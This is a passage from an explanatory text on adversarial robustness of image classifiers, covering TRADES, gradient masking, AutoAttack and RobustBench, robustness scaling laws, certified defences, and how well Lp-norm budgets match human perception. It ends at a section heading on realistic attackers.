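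The attack inside TRADES searches for the x′ whose prediction differs most from the prediction for x. At x itself, the difference and its gradient are both zero, so the attack first adds a little random noise to x and then takes PGD steps.

With a mid-sized network on CIFAR-10, raising β from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7% and raised robust accuracy from 26.5% to 50.6%. Zhang and colleagues then trained a larger network and compared it with Mądry's under a 20-step PGD attack with a budget of 0.031 (8/255, rounded).

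| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.3% | 47.0% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 88.6% | 49.1% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.9% | 56.6% |

At β = 1, TRADES did better on both measures, so Mądry's network had not reached the best available compromise.

TRADES can also learn from unlabelled images because its robustness term does not use the correct label. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) uses it this way. A standard network first labels the extra images, and a new network then learns to match those labels and to keep its predictions stable under attack.

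## The CIFAR-10 leaderboard at 8/255

A high robust accuracy can mean that a network is hard to fool, or only that the attack was weak. After Mądry and colleagues measured 45.8% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, other researchers reported much higher figures. They usually chose the attack themselves, and many of the figures fell sharply when someone else attacked the same networks. Researchers now mostly rely on a fixed set of attacks called AutoAttack and a public leaderboard called RobustBench. Against AutoAttack, Mądry's network scores 44%, and the best network on the leaderboard scores 75%.

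### Gradient masking

Gradient masking defeats PGD and most other white-box attacks because the gradient does not lead to the adversarial examples that exist within the budget. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018 whose designers all claimed white-box robustness. Seven relied on gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues adapted attacks to each of these defences and broke six completely and the other partly.

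Some of the defences process the image with an operation that has no useful gradient. For example, a defence might round every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before passing the image to the network. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives PGD no direction to move in. But an attacker with a budget of 8 can raise a pixel from 116 to 124, which changes its rounded value from 112 to 128. The attack by Athalye and colleagues relies on the processed image still resembling the original. It runs the image through the rounding and the network as usual, but computes the gradient as if the rounding had changed nothing. Each step is slightly wrong, but over many steps the attack still succeeds.

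Other defences alter the image at random, so the gradient for one draw is a poor guide to the next. Averaging the gradient over many draws, a method called expectation over transformation, solves this. A few defences run a long optimisation on the image before classifying it, which makes the gradient vanish or explode. Athalye and colleagues attacked these by searching only among images that the optimisation leaves unchanged.

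On CIFAR-10, with an L-infinity budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), the adapted attacks reduced four of the defences to accuracies between 0% and 9%. Mądry's PGD-trained network kept 47% accuracy.

Athalye and colleagues also list five signs of gradient masking:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient missed.
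- A larger budget does not help the attacker.
- Even an unlimited budget leaves some images correctly classified.

Researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the list does not cover every case, so a defence can pass all five checks and still mask its gradient.

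### AutoAttack

Adapting an attack to each new defence takes time and skill. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) therefore propose a minimum test that needs no tuning. They trace many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss.

The trouble with cross-entropy is that it depends on the scale of the logits. Suppose a network's three highest logits for an image are 10 for the correct class, then 7 and 4. The softmax gives the correct class a probability of about 95%, and PGD has a clear gradient. If the designer multiplies all logits by 100, every image keeps its label, so the network is exactly as robust as before. But the probability of the correct class is now so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1 and the gradient to 0. On one published network, an attack using cross-entropy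 left accuracy at 79.7%, while an attack using Croce and Hein's replacement loss brought it down to 41.2%. The replacement is the difference of logits ratio:

DLR = −(z_y − largest other logit) / (z₁ − z₃)

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest logits. In the example, the value is −(10 − 7)/(10 − 4) = −0.5, and it stays at −0.5 after the multiplication. The value becomes positive when the network misclassifies the image.

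Croce and Hein wrote a version of PGD, called Auto-PGD, that adjusts its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε. At set points in the run, it checks how many of the recent steps raised the loss. If fewer than three quarters did, it halves the step size and goes back to the image with the highest loss so far.

AutoAttack runs four attacks in turn, each only on the images that have survived so far:

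1. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy takes 100 steps.
2. Auto-PGD with a targeted form of the DLR loss aims at nine wrong classes, one after another. On CIFAR-10 these are all the wrong classes there are.
3. FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, again with nine targets.
4. Square Attack is a black-box attack that makes random changes and keeps those that help, with up to 5,000 queries per image. Since it uses no gradient, masking does not stop it.

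An image counts towards a network's robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein ran the test on 49 networks without random components, and for all but one it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for 8. The robust accuracy of one CIFAR-10 defence fell from 66.9% to 26.9%. Mądry's network lost only 3 points and ended at 44.04%.

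### RobustBench

Croce and colleagues built the RobustBench leaderboard around AutoAttack. They admit only networks that generally have non-zero gradients, always give the same output for the same image, and run no optimisation while classifying. These rules exclude the main designs that had seemed robust only because standard attacks failed on them. They also exclude any randomised defence that works, a bias that Croce and colleagues accept until someone finds a reliable standard test for such defences.

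Entrants must describe their network in a public paper and normally share its parameters, so that the organisers can run AutoAttack themselves. AutoAttack prints a warning if Square Attack, which is a black-box attack, lowers accuracy more than 0.2 points below the level the gradient-based attacks reached, since a black-box attack should not do better than they do. Croce and colleagues added this check after a network with a reported accuracy of 52.4% scored 18.5% under AutoAttack. When they restarted Square Attack 30 times, accuracy fell to 7.4%.

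The leaderboard also shows the result of any outside attack that beats AutoAttack. Every score is still an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy, because the attacks may have missed some adversarial examples and finding the exact value for a large network takes far too much computation.

### From 44% to 75%

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, raised the record to 73.71%. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, then modified the same network and reached 75.28%. The table lists the main steps to this record, all measured with AutoAttack or a slightly stronger combination of attacks.

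| Year | What was new | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | PGD training | 44.04% |
| 2019 | TRADES (at 0.031) | 53.08% |
| 2019 | Extra training images | 59.53% |
| 2020 | A 70-layer network with extra images | 65.87% |
| 2021 | Better data augmentation with extra images | 66.56% |
| 2023 | Synthetic images from better diffusion models | 70.69% |
| 2023 | A modified network design | 71.07% |
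| 2024 | A better balance of network size and data, and more computation | 73.71% |
| 2024 | MeanSparse | 75.28% |

Most rows changed several things at once, so the differences between rows do not measure the effect of any single change. More data was probably the largest influence. Mądry's network had failed mainly on new images, which more data can fix, and CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. Researchers first added other photographs, then tens of millions of synthetic images from generative models. The training objective has changed less. Bartoldson and colleagues still used TRADES, with ten PGD steps per image.

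MeanSparse needs no further training. Amini and colleagues freeze the network and run the training set through it once to find the mean and standard deviation of each internal channel. Before each activation function, they then add an operation that replaces any value close to its channel's mean with that mean. They reason that small variations around the mean carry little information about the class, but an attacker can exploit them. They choose the width of this band to give the best robustness without hurting clean accuracy.

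The operation has zero gradient inside the band, so Amini and colleagues add it only after training. The flat region can also hinder an attacker's gradient, so part of the 1.57-point gain could come from masking. Square Attack gives some protection against mistaking masking for robustness. A more direct check would be an attack that ignores the operation when computing the gradient, as in the rounding example.

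Bunzel reported in *VanillaBench* (2026) that MeanSparse was still the most robust CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench in July 2026. But the leaderboard's newest model dated from 2024, so there may be more robust networks that nobody has submitted.

### A scaling law for robustness

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether larger networks and more data would eventually solve the problem. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, more than 230 runs in all. They also varied the quality of the images, which they measured by FID, a statistical distance between synthetic and real images that is 0 when the two match. They then fitted a formula for the loss, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. For perfect synthetic images it is:

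loss = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89/D^0.23 + 0.48

The first two terms shrink as the network and the training set grow, but slowly. Ten times as many images reduce the second term by only 41%. The 0.48 never shrinks. For imperfect images, the formula multiplies 0.48 by (1 + FID)^0.16 and 9.89 by (1 + FID)^−0.28, so poor images raise the floor and make additional ones less useful. A second fit converts loss to accuracy under a PGD attack, which is usually about a point higher than under AutoAttack:

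accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss

The record network had 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million images, counting repeats. The images had an FID of about 1.7. The three terms are about 0.06, 0.08 and 0.56, which add up to a loss of 0.70. The predicted accuracy at that loss is about 74%, close to the measured 73.71%. With images of the same quality, an infinitely large network and training set would still have a loss of 0.56 and reach only about 84% accuracy. With perfect images, the maximum accuracy would be about 90%.

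The fit also showed that the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. With the same training compute, a network less than a third of its size reached 71.59%, compared with the record holder's 70.69%.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance, which they put at around 90%, would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, even with unlimited perfect data. That would occupy 25,000 high-end graphics processors for roughly 3,000 years. The record network took a little over 10²¹ operations, so the estimate extends the curve by nearly nine powers of ten. It also falls where the curve is almost flat, so a tiny change in the fit greatly changes the required computation. Another formula, fitted to much the same runs, has a floor of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which puts the ceiling at about 87%. The figure of 10³⁰ is therefore much less certain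 than the conclusion that scale alone would require an impractical amount of computation.

### Attacked images that fool people

A ceiling below 100% could come from a flaw in the formula, or perfect accuracy could be impossible on this task. To find out which, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 test images (out of 10,000) that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team, along with GPT-4, labelled each attacked image and rated their confidence as low or high. The three team members then labelled the clean versions.

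On average, the people classified about 64% of the attacked images correctly, a quarter less than on the clean versions. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would have been right about all 7,371 images that the network classified correctly, which gives an overall human accuracy of 90.46%. The same calculation gives 85.31% for GPT-4.

An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four people gave it the original label, or if one did with high confidence. This left 727 invalid images, about 7% of the test set. Some showed nothing recognisable. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network because the perturbation had, for example, made a horse look like a dog. Without the invalid images, the network's score rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

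At 8/255 on images of 32 by 32 pixels, some permitted perturbations evidently change what the image shows, and a network that still gives the original label is scored as correct even though people would call its answer wrong. This may happen more often with more robust networks. Bartoldson and colleagues cite evidence that attacks on such networks fool people more easily, which fits what Tsipras and colleagues saw with larger budgets.

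The study is too small to establish that human accuracy is 90%. All three participants belonged to the team and knew the dataset. They never saw the other 7,371 images, and any mistakes on those would lower the estimate. They also mislabelled some of the clean images, so the perturbation did not cause all their errors. Most importantly, AutoAttack generated the images to fool the network, and Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge that the 90.46% does not measure how well people would do against an attack aimed at them. The match with the scaling law's 90% is suggestive, but the two figures measure different things, and each is uncertain by several points.

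### The cost in clean accuracy

RobustBench lists each network's clean accuracy but not the clean accuracy an ordinary network would have achieved. Bunzel calculated the difference between the two for all 186 adversarially trained models on four RobustBench leaderboards. The table gives the average difference in percentage points.

| Leaderboard | Models | Against the best ordinary model | Against the same or a similar architecture | Exact architecture matches only |
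|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, 8/255 | 98 | −12.01 | −7.59 | −7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 20 | −7.71 | −3.50 | −4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity, 8/255 | 38 | −29.47 | −17.47 | −13.96 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity, 4/255 | 30 | −17.88 | −8.52 | −8.52 |

Comparing a robust network with the best ordinary model shows how much accuracy one gives up by choosing the robust network. This gap overstates the accuracy lost to adversarial training itself, because the best ordinary models also have better architectures. On CIFAR-10 under the L-infinity norm, the gap falls from 12 points to about 8 when the networks compared have the same architecture.

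Even the matched figures are approximate. For 94 models, Bunzel found no published accuracy for an ordinary network of the same design and used the accuracy of a related network instead. The ordinary and robust networks were also trained by different projects using different recipes, and about a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 models in the L-infinity track used extra data.

The averages also include many old networks. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models in the L-infinity track average 93.65% clean accuracy, 5.85 points below the best ordinary model. Mądry's network, at about 87%, was more than 12 points below that model. Robustness and clean accuracy have therefore improved together over the years, although adversarial training still lowers clean accuracy at any given time.

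### Alternatives to a single budget

A score at 8/255 does not show how a network behaves at 4/255 or 12/255. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) propose measuring the smallest perturbation that fools the network on each image, as Szegedy and colleagues did in 2013. This single set of measurements gives robust accuracy at every budget, because robust accuracy is the share of images whose smallest perturbation exceeds the budget. If five images need perturbations of 2, 5, 9, 12 and 20 brightness steps, robust accuracy is 80% at a budget of 4, 60% at 8 and 20% at 16.

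To rank networks without choosing a budget, Scionis and colleagues compare the area under each network's curve with the area for an imaginary network that does as well on each image as whichever real network does best on it. The score depends on which networks are compared, so adding one can change it.

Their results suggest that testing at a single budget is less misleading under the L-infinity norm than under others. Among 30 networks, they observed only one L-infinity case, on ImageNet, in which two defences swapped ranks above the standard budget. At the standard budget, AutoAttack was stronger than their attacks by 0.2 points on average. Because their attacks all use gradients, they could also overestimate the robustness of a defence that masks gradients. AutoAttack avoids this weakness by including Square Attack, which needs no gradients.

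The choice of norm mattered much more. The CIFAR-10 network that ranked first of 20 under the L-infinity norm came 13th under L0, 14th under L1 and 16th under L2. It classified about 67% of images correctly at 8/255, but under 10% when the attacker could instead distribute a total change of 12 in any way across the pixel values, which range from 0 to 1.

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures probabilistic robustness, the probability that a network still gives the correct label after a random perturbation drawn from a stated distribution within the budget. If one permitted perturbation in a million causes an error, the image scores 0.999999, whereas robust accuracy counts it as a failure if an attack finds that perturbation. A comparison of 229 networks on seven datasets showed that adversarial training usually improved both measures. Training methods designed for random perturbations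 kept more clean accuracy but gave less protection against attacks. Probabilistic robustness suits an engineer who worries about sensor noise and can accept a small risk, but it is a poor guide to robustness against an attacker who can compute the gradient.

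## Handwritten digits that change identity inside the budget

Robust accuracy assumes that no perturbation within the budget changes what the image shows. This assumption looked safe for MNIST under the L-infinity norm. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) compared digits from different classes. The closest pair by L1 distance (the sum of the absolute pixel differences) was a 7 and a 9, and at least one pixel still differed by 0.996 on a scale from 0 to 1. By that measure, a budget of 0.3 or 0.4 seems far too small to turn one digit into another.

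In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) altered MNIST digits within the perturbation budget. The altered images do not occur in MNIST, but people read many of them as a different digit from the original. A network with a mathematical guarantee of robustness nearly always assigned them the original label.

### Two opposite failures

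Tramèr and colleagues compare the classifier with an "oracle" that gives every image its true label or marks it as unrecognisable. In their experiments, the oracle is a group of people. Starting from an image x that the classifier labels correctly, they define two kinds of adversarial example within a distance ε of x:

- For a sensitivity-based adversarial example, the classifier changes its answer although the true label is assumed to be the same.
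- For an invariance-based adversarial example, the classifier keeps its answer although the true label has changed to another class.

FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack search only for sensitivity-based examples, and a classifier can have none of these and still be useless. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the same research, gives the extreme case of a classifier that returns the same label for every image. No perturbation can change that label, even one that replaces the whole image.

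In a more realistic case, the classifier rounds every pixel to black or white before classifying the digit. Rounding removes most small perturbations, but it also removes a grey stroke of brightness 0.45, which is easy to see on a black background. Jacobsen and colleagues show a 1 and a 4 that become identical after rounding.

Ignoring part of the input can cause both failures. Jacobsen and colleagues built a classifier to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3, in 500 dimensions. It computes a point's distance from the centre but leaves out 10 of the coordinates. It classifies ordinary test points almost perfectly. But an attacker can slide a point along the outer sphere until enough of its length lies in the ignored coordinates, and the classifier then assigns it to the inner sphere. The attacker can also lengthen an inner point in the ignored coordinates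 until it reaches the outer sphere, and the classifier still assigns it to the inner one.

### Why no budget prevents both

Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the oracle if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. The L-infinity norm is not aligned. Suppose the nearest image people read as a 5 is 0.35 away from a particular 3, and a copy of the 3 on a grey background is 0.5 away. With a budget of 0.3, a network can be perfectly robust and still misread the grey copy, because the training objective does not cover it. Any budget that includes the grey copy also includes the 5, so a network that is perfectly robust with a budget of 0.5 calls the 5 a 3, because it must give the same label to everything within 0.5 of the original.

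Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding an aligned distance to replace the norm is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Given an aligned distance, one could keep a single labelled example of each class and assign any new image to the class of the nearest example. This classifier would never make a mistake, because alignment means that an image is always closer to examples of its own class than to examples of any other. Conversely, a perfect classifier gives an aligned distance, which is 0 between images of the same class and 1 between images of different classes.

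The lemma rules out a perfect distance as a shortcut to robustness. It is only a limited objection to budgets, because a budget only has to preserve the label close to each image, while alignment has to hold for every pair of images, however far apart. The lemma also does not rule out distances that are imperfect but better than a norm, such as those learned from human judgements.

### Certifying a box

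Tramèr and colleagues tested their digits on a network with certified robustness and on networks whose robustness had been tested only with attacks. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within the budget makes the network misread the image. An attack can fail to find such a perturbation even when one exists. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) show a handwritten 8 on which PGD found no error at ε = 0.1, even with 200 steps and 10 restarts, but an exhaustive search of the same budget found a perturbation that made the network read it as a 2.

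The L-infinity norm is convenient for this because its budget sets separate lower and upper limits for each pixel. Interval bound propagation passes these limits through the network layer by layer. The table shows this calculation for one neuron with three inputs, a bias of −0.4 and a budget of 0.1.

| Weight | Pixel value | Permitted range | Lowest contribution | Highest contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
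| 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| −3 | 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.4 | −1.2 | −0.6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Bias | | | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Total | | | −0.2 | 1.0 |

The neuron's value is 0.4 without a perturbation. A perturbation within the budget can move it by up to 0.1 × (2 + 3 + 1) = 0.6 either way, which is ε times the L1 norm of the weights, as in the derivation of FGSM. A ReLU unit then turns the interval from −0.2 to 1.0 into one from 0 to 1.0. The same calculation is repeated for the next layer, with these limits as its input box. If the correct class's lowest possible logit is above every other class's highest possible logit, no perturbation within the budget can change the label.

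The limits are exact for one neuron but become loose after several layers, because the method ignores how neurons vary together. For example, if two neurons both copy a pixel that ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, their difference is always zero, but the method only limits it to between −0.2 and 0.2. For an ordinary network, the final limits are usually too wide to prove anything.

Gowal and colleagues therefore trained networks to have tight limits. Part of their loss used the worst case the limits allow, with the correct class's logit at its lowest and every other logit at its highest. They started at ε = 0 and raised it slowly, because the limits are so loose early on that training otherwise becomes unstable. Computing the limits takes only about as much computation as two forward passes. At ε = 0.4 on MNIST, interval bounds alone could not certify a correct answer for 15.01% of test images, a share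 called the verified error. A much slower solver lowered it only to 14.88%, so the limits had become tight.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, combined interval bounds with a tighter method and reduced this error to 12.06% on MNIST at ε = 0.4, which is a certified accuracy of about 88%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, their best certified accuracy was only 33%.

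### Why random smoothing certifies this norm poorly

Randomised smoothing can certify much larger networks. It adds Gaussian noise to the image many times and returns the class that the network predicts most often. If the noise has standard deviation σ, and the two most frequent classes have probabilities p₁ and p₂, the answer is constant within an L2 distance of:

r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

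Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, r is about 0.64. An L-infinity certificate then comes from fitting a cube inside the L2 ball. The largest such cube allows each of the d pixel values to change by r/√d, which is about 3/255 for a CIFAR-10 image but only 0.4/255 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels.

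Other kinds of noise do not help much. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) proves that noise that guarantees a fixed L-infinity radius for every possible base classifier must have variance that grows in proportion to d in at least 99% of the pixel values. Pixel values have a fixed range, so in a large enough image the noise hides the picture. Smoothing can therefore do little better than dividing the Gaussian radius by √d. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) reaches the same conclusion for noise drawn independently for each pixel value. Both results concern guarantees that don't use the network's internals, unlike interval bounds, which depend on its weights.

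### Making a 3 into a 5

To change a digit's identity automatically, Tramèr and colleagues took training images of other digits and rotated, shifted, sheared and resized them slightly. They looked for the transformed image closest to the original, usually among classes that are easy to reach. For a 1, for example, they considered only 7s and 4s. Their program then moved every pixel towards its value in that image, by at most ε. The attack doesn't use a classifier, so the same images can test any classifier.

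At ε = 0.3, a black pixel where the target digit has a white stroke rises to 0.3, while a white pixel that should disappear falls only to 0.7. The old stroke is still much brighter than the new one. At ε = 0.4, the values are 0.4 and 0.6, so the two strokes are almost equally bright and people are more likely to see the new digit.

Tramèr and colleagues automatically generated 100 images for each budget. One member of the team also altered 50 test digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then classified 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of the people who saw the image gave it the same new label.

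| L-infinity attack | Labels changed |
|---|---|
| Automated, ε = 0.3 | 21% |
| By hand, ε = 0.3 | 26% |
| Automated, ε = 0.4 | 37% |
| By hand, ε = 0.4 | 88% |

All the evaluators agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% agreed on the other two, so confusing handwriting does not explain these results. The hand-made images at 0.4 are the strongest evidence because they show that for most digits the budget contains an image of another digit, even if the automated search fails to find it. The lower figures are therefore minimums that a better search might raise.

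### A correct proof about the wrong label

The network with 87% certified accuracy gave the original label to 96% of the automated images at ε = 0.4, which is almost perfect robustness by the usual measure. But its labels matched the human labels on only 60% of these images according to the paper's introduction, or 63% according to its results section. On the hand-made images, they matched 12% of the time, about the same as random guessing among ten digits.

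The proof is still valid, since it guarantees only that the network keeps the original label throughout the box, and the network did. But keeping the label shouldn't be called accuracy when the box contains other digits. The agreement figures are also close to those expected from a network that never changes its answer, since people changed the label on 37% of the automated images and 88% of the hand-made ones.

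Networks trained by other methods had the same problem. The table shows how often they agreed with people on the automated images whose label had changed. The Binary-ABS network rounds pixels to black or white.

| Network | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 33% | 51% |
| PGD training at 0.3 | 0% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS | 0% | 8% |

Each figure comes from only a few dozen images. Even the undefended network missed many of the changes, and the robust networks missed far more. When Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks with PGD, those trained with larger budgets agreed with people less often. Even a network trained with a budget below 0.1 did worse on these digits than one with no defence. This is odd, because robustness hardly extends past the training budget. A network trained at 0.3 scored only 7% under PGD at 0.4.

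Tramèr and colleagues attribute these networks' success on ordinary test digits, despite ignoring changes that matter, to how tidy the dataset is. MNIST digits are centred and upright, so a network can rely on properties that happen to identify a digit in MNIST but do not define it. For instance, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue to an 8, and a perturbation of 0.4 hardly changes it.

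They formalise this with an artificial task in which one feature equals +½ or −½, and its sign is the true label. Another feature equals +1 or −1, and its sign almost always matches the label in the training data. A classifier that uses only this larger feature is accurate and withstands any perturbation up to 0.99. But a perturbation just over 0.5 can reverse the true label without changing the classifier's prediction.

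The obvious remedy is to vary the accidental properties during training. Tramèr and colleagues rotated and shifted the digits before adding the adversarial perturbation. The resulting networks' labels matched people's more often. The networks were also harder to train at large budgets, as expected if some of the training labels are wrong. Networks trained at large budgets still did worse than an undefended network on the altered digits.

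### Norms compared with human sight

Tramèr's evaluators saw digits, but Sharif, Bauer and Reiter also tested norms on photographs. For *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (2018), they recruited 399 people online to classify MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. For the L-infinity test, they altered 100 photographs using PGD with a budget of 0.1, or about 25/255. After each PGD step, they adjusted the image to raise or lower its structural similarity to the original, a score based on brightness, contrast and local pattern. Separate groups of people saw the unaltered photographs and each altered version.

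People classified 91% of the unaltered photographs correctly, 79% of those altered to stay similar, and only 36% of those altered to look different. Both altered versions had the same L-infinity budget, so the norm did not determine whether people could recognise the object. The L2 norm had the same weakness, since at an L2 distance of 6, accuracy was 89% for the similar versions and 57% for the dissimilar ones.

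A large norm does not guarantee a visible change either. Sharif and colleagues cite photographs that look much the same to a person after a slight rotation and shift, even though at least one pixel value has changed by 0.87 or more.

People notice a change to an image long before they mistake a cat for a dog, so classification is a coarse test. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) measured when people first notice a change. Participants saw a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed a key to strengthen a perturbation until the image looked just noticeably different. The researchers repeated this for ten kinds of perturbation on each photograph and kept the results of 42 attentive participants out of 68.

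If people judged changes by a particular norm, every just-noticeable change to the same photograph would have the same size in that norm. In the cat photograph, the median participant noticed a change to a small rectangle at 35 brightness steps and a change to a large one at 12. The table gives the sizes of these median changes in three norms. The 3-norm is the cube root of the sum of the cubed changes.

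| Norm | Small rectangle (288 values) | Large rectangle (30,603 values) | Larger divided by smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 594 | 2,099 | 3.5 |
| 3-norm | 231 | 375 | 1.6 |
| L-infinity | 35 | 12 | 2.9 |

The L2 norm gives too much weight to the number of altered values and the L-infinity norm ignores it, so a norm between them does better. Across all the perturbations, the 3-norm varied less than any other measure tested, including structural similarity and a distance based on a network's internal features, but it still varied a lot. Sen and colleagues also changed 288 red values in the cat photograph, either scattered at random or around the eyes. Any norm of this family gives the two perturbations the same size at the same strength, but the median participant noticed the scattered change at 62 steps and the change to the eyes at 37, so no such norm can fully match what people notice.

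The data also bear on whether the usual budgets are invisible. The median participant noticed FGSM noise on the panda when the total change averaged about 4 steps per pixel value, but Kurakin and colleagues had judged 8/255 imperceptible on a screen. The noise was easier for participants to notice than for an ordinary viewer, because they watched it grow and could return to the original.

### Perturbations that sway people

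In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether a visible perturbation only looks like noise to people or pushes them towards the same wrong class as the network. They attacked ten networks at once with a budget of 32/255, adding a layer in front of each network that blurred the image roughly as the eye does. They then showed the resulting images to 38 people for about 70 milliseconds each and asked them to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

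People made more mistakes on the adversarial images than on images where only the perturbation was flipped upside down, which contain the same amount of noise. In another test, people chose between two wrong labels for an image, such as an aeroplane altered towards "dog", and they picked the attacker's class more often than chance. With unlimited time, they generally saw the original object, so the perturbations had misled them without changing what the images showed.

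In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) removed the time limit and used budgets from 2/255 to 16/255. In one experiment, they showed people two altered versions of the same photograph, such as one altered towards a cat and one towards a truck, and asked which looked more like a cat. At 2/255, people chose the version altered towards the named class 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A network that was not used in the attack chose it 85.3% of the time. The effect on people grew with the budget but remained small.

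However, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that people and networks agreed only weakly on adversarial images, and that agreement fell almost to chance after controls for the choice of images and possible answers. Veerabadran and colleagues' paired design avoids part of this problem, because people chose differently between the same two images depending on the question. Their result is good evidence of a slight shared bias. When they asked people to classify single images, people made few mistakes even at 16/255.

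### Smaller budgets on natural images

This last result supports the main objection to Tramèr and colleagues, that their examples depend on unusually large budgets. A budget of 0.4 is 102/255, about 13 times the usual limit for CIFAR-10 and 25 times that for ImageNet. Sharif and colleagues also acknowledge that budgets smaller than theirs may be too small to mislead people. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only vision dataset on which networks had become robust to large perturbations, and they expect the problem to appear on other datasets as networks improve.

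The reply is convincing for photographs of ordinary size when the budget is 4/255. In one of Tramèr's examples, a perturbation with an L2 norm of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple. This budget also rules out that example, because no one could make the replacement by changing each pixel value by a few steps.

The reply is weaker at somewhat larger budgets. Tramèr and colleagues cite an attack by Co and colleagues in which a perturbation of 16/255 made a picture of a cat look like a shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet class. On the small images of CIFAR-10, the problem already appears at the standard budget of 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues judged about 7% of the test images invalid after an attack of that size on their best network. These invalid images matter little for a network with 45% robust accuracy, but they limit how far a score of 75% can meaningfully rise.

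Reducing the budget enough to preserve every label also excludes the slight rotations and shifts that people barely notice. An attacker can still use them against a network that is perfectly robust within that budget.

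## The proposal to replace the norm with realistic attackers

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) proposes that researchers start from the attacker instead of a norm. They would first find out who would attack a given system and what that person could submit to it, then decide which inputs a defence has to handle. Ian Goodfellow, who had introduced the L-infinity budget in 2014, was a co-author.

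Gilmer and colleagues found the same rules in more than fifty papers on defences. Under these rules, the attacker receives an image drawn at random from the data and may add any perturbation whose norm is at most ε. Many of these papers gave security as their motive, but Gilmer and colleagues knew of none that used the rules to protect a real system.

### What an attacker can submit

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by how much freedom they have. The table runs from the least freedom to the most.

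| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input, changed so slightly that a person cannot tell it from the original | None found |
| A given input, changed in any way that preserves its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Any input that a person would take for a genuine one | Getting past a face-recognition camera in disguise while guards watch |
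| Any input that carries a required content | Spam and malware |
| Any input at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

The starting point matters as much as the size of the change. Someone who wants to post compromising pictures of a particular person has to keep that person recognisable. A troll who wants any objectionable picture on the site can try many and keep whichever gets through. A spammer can design an advertisement from scratch so that the filter misreads it, in which case there is no original image to measure a distance from.

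### Why few attackers need an invisible change

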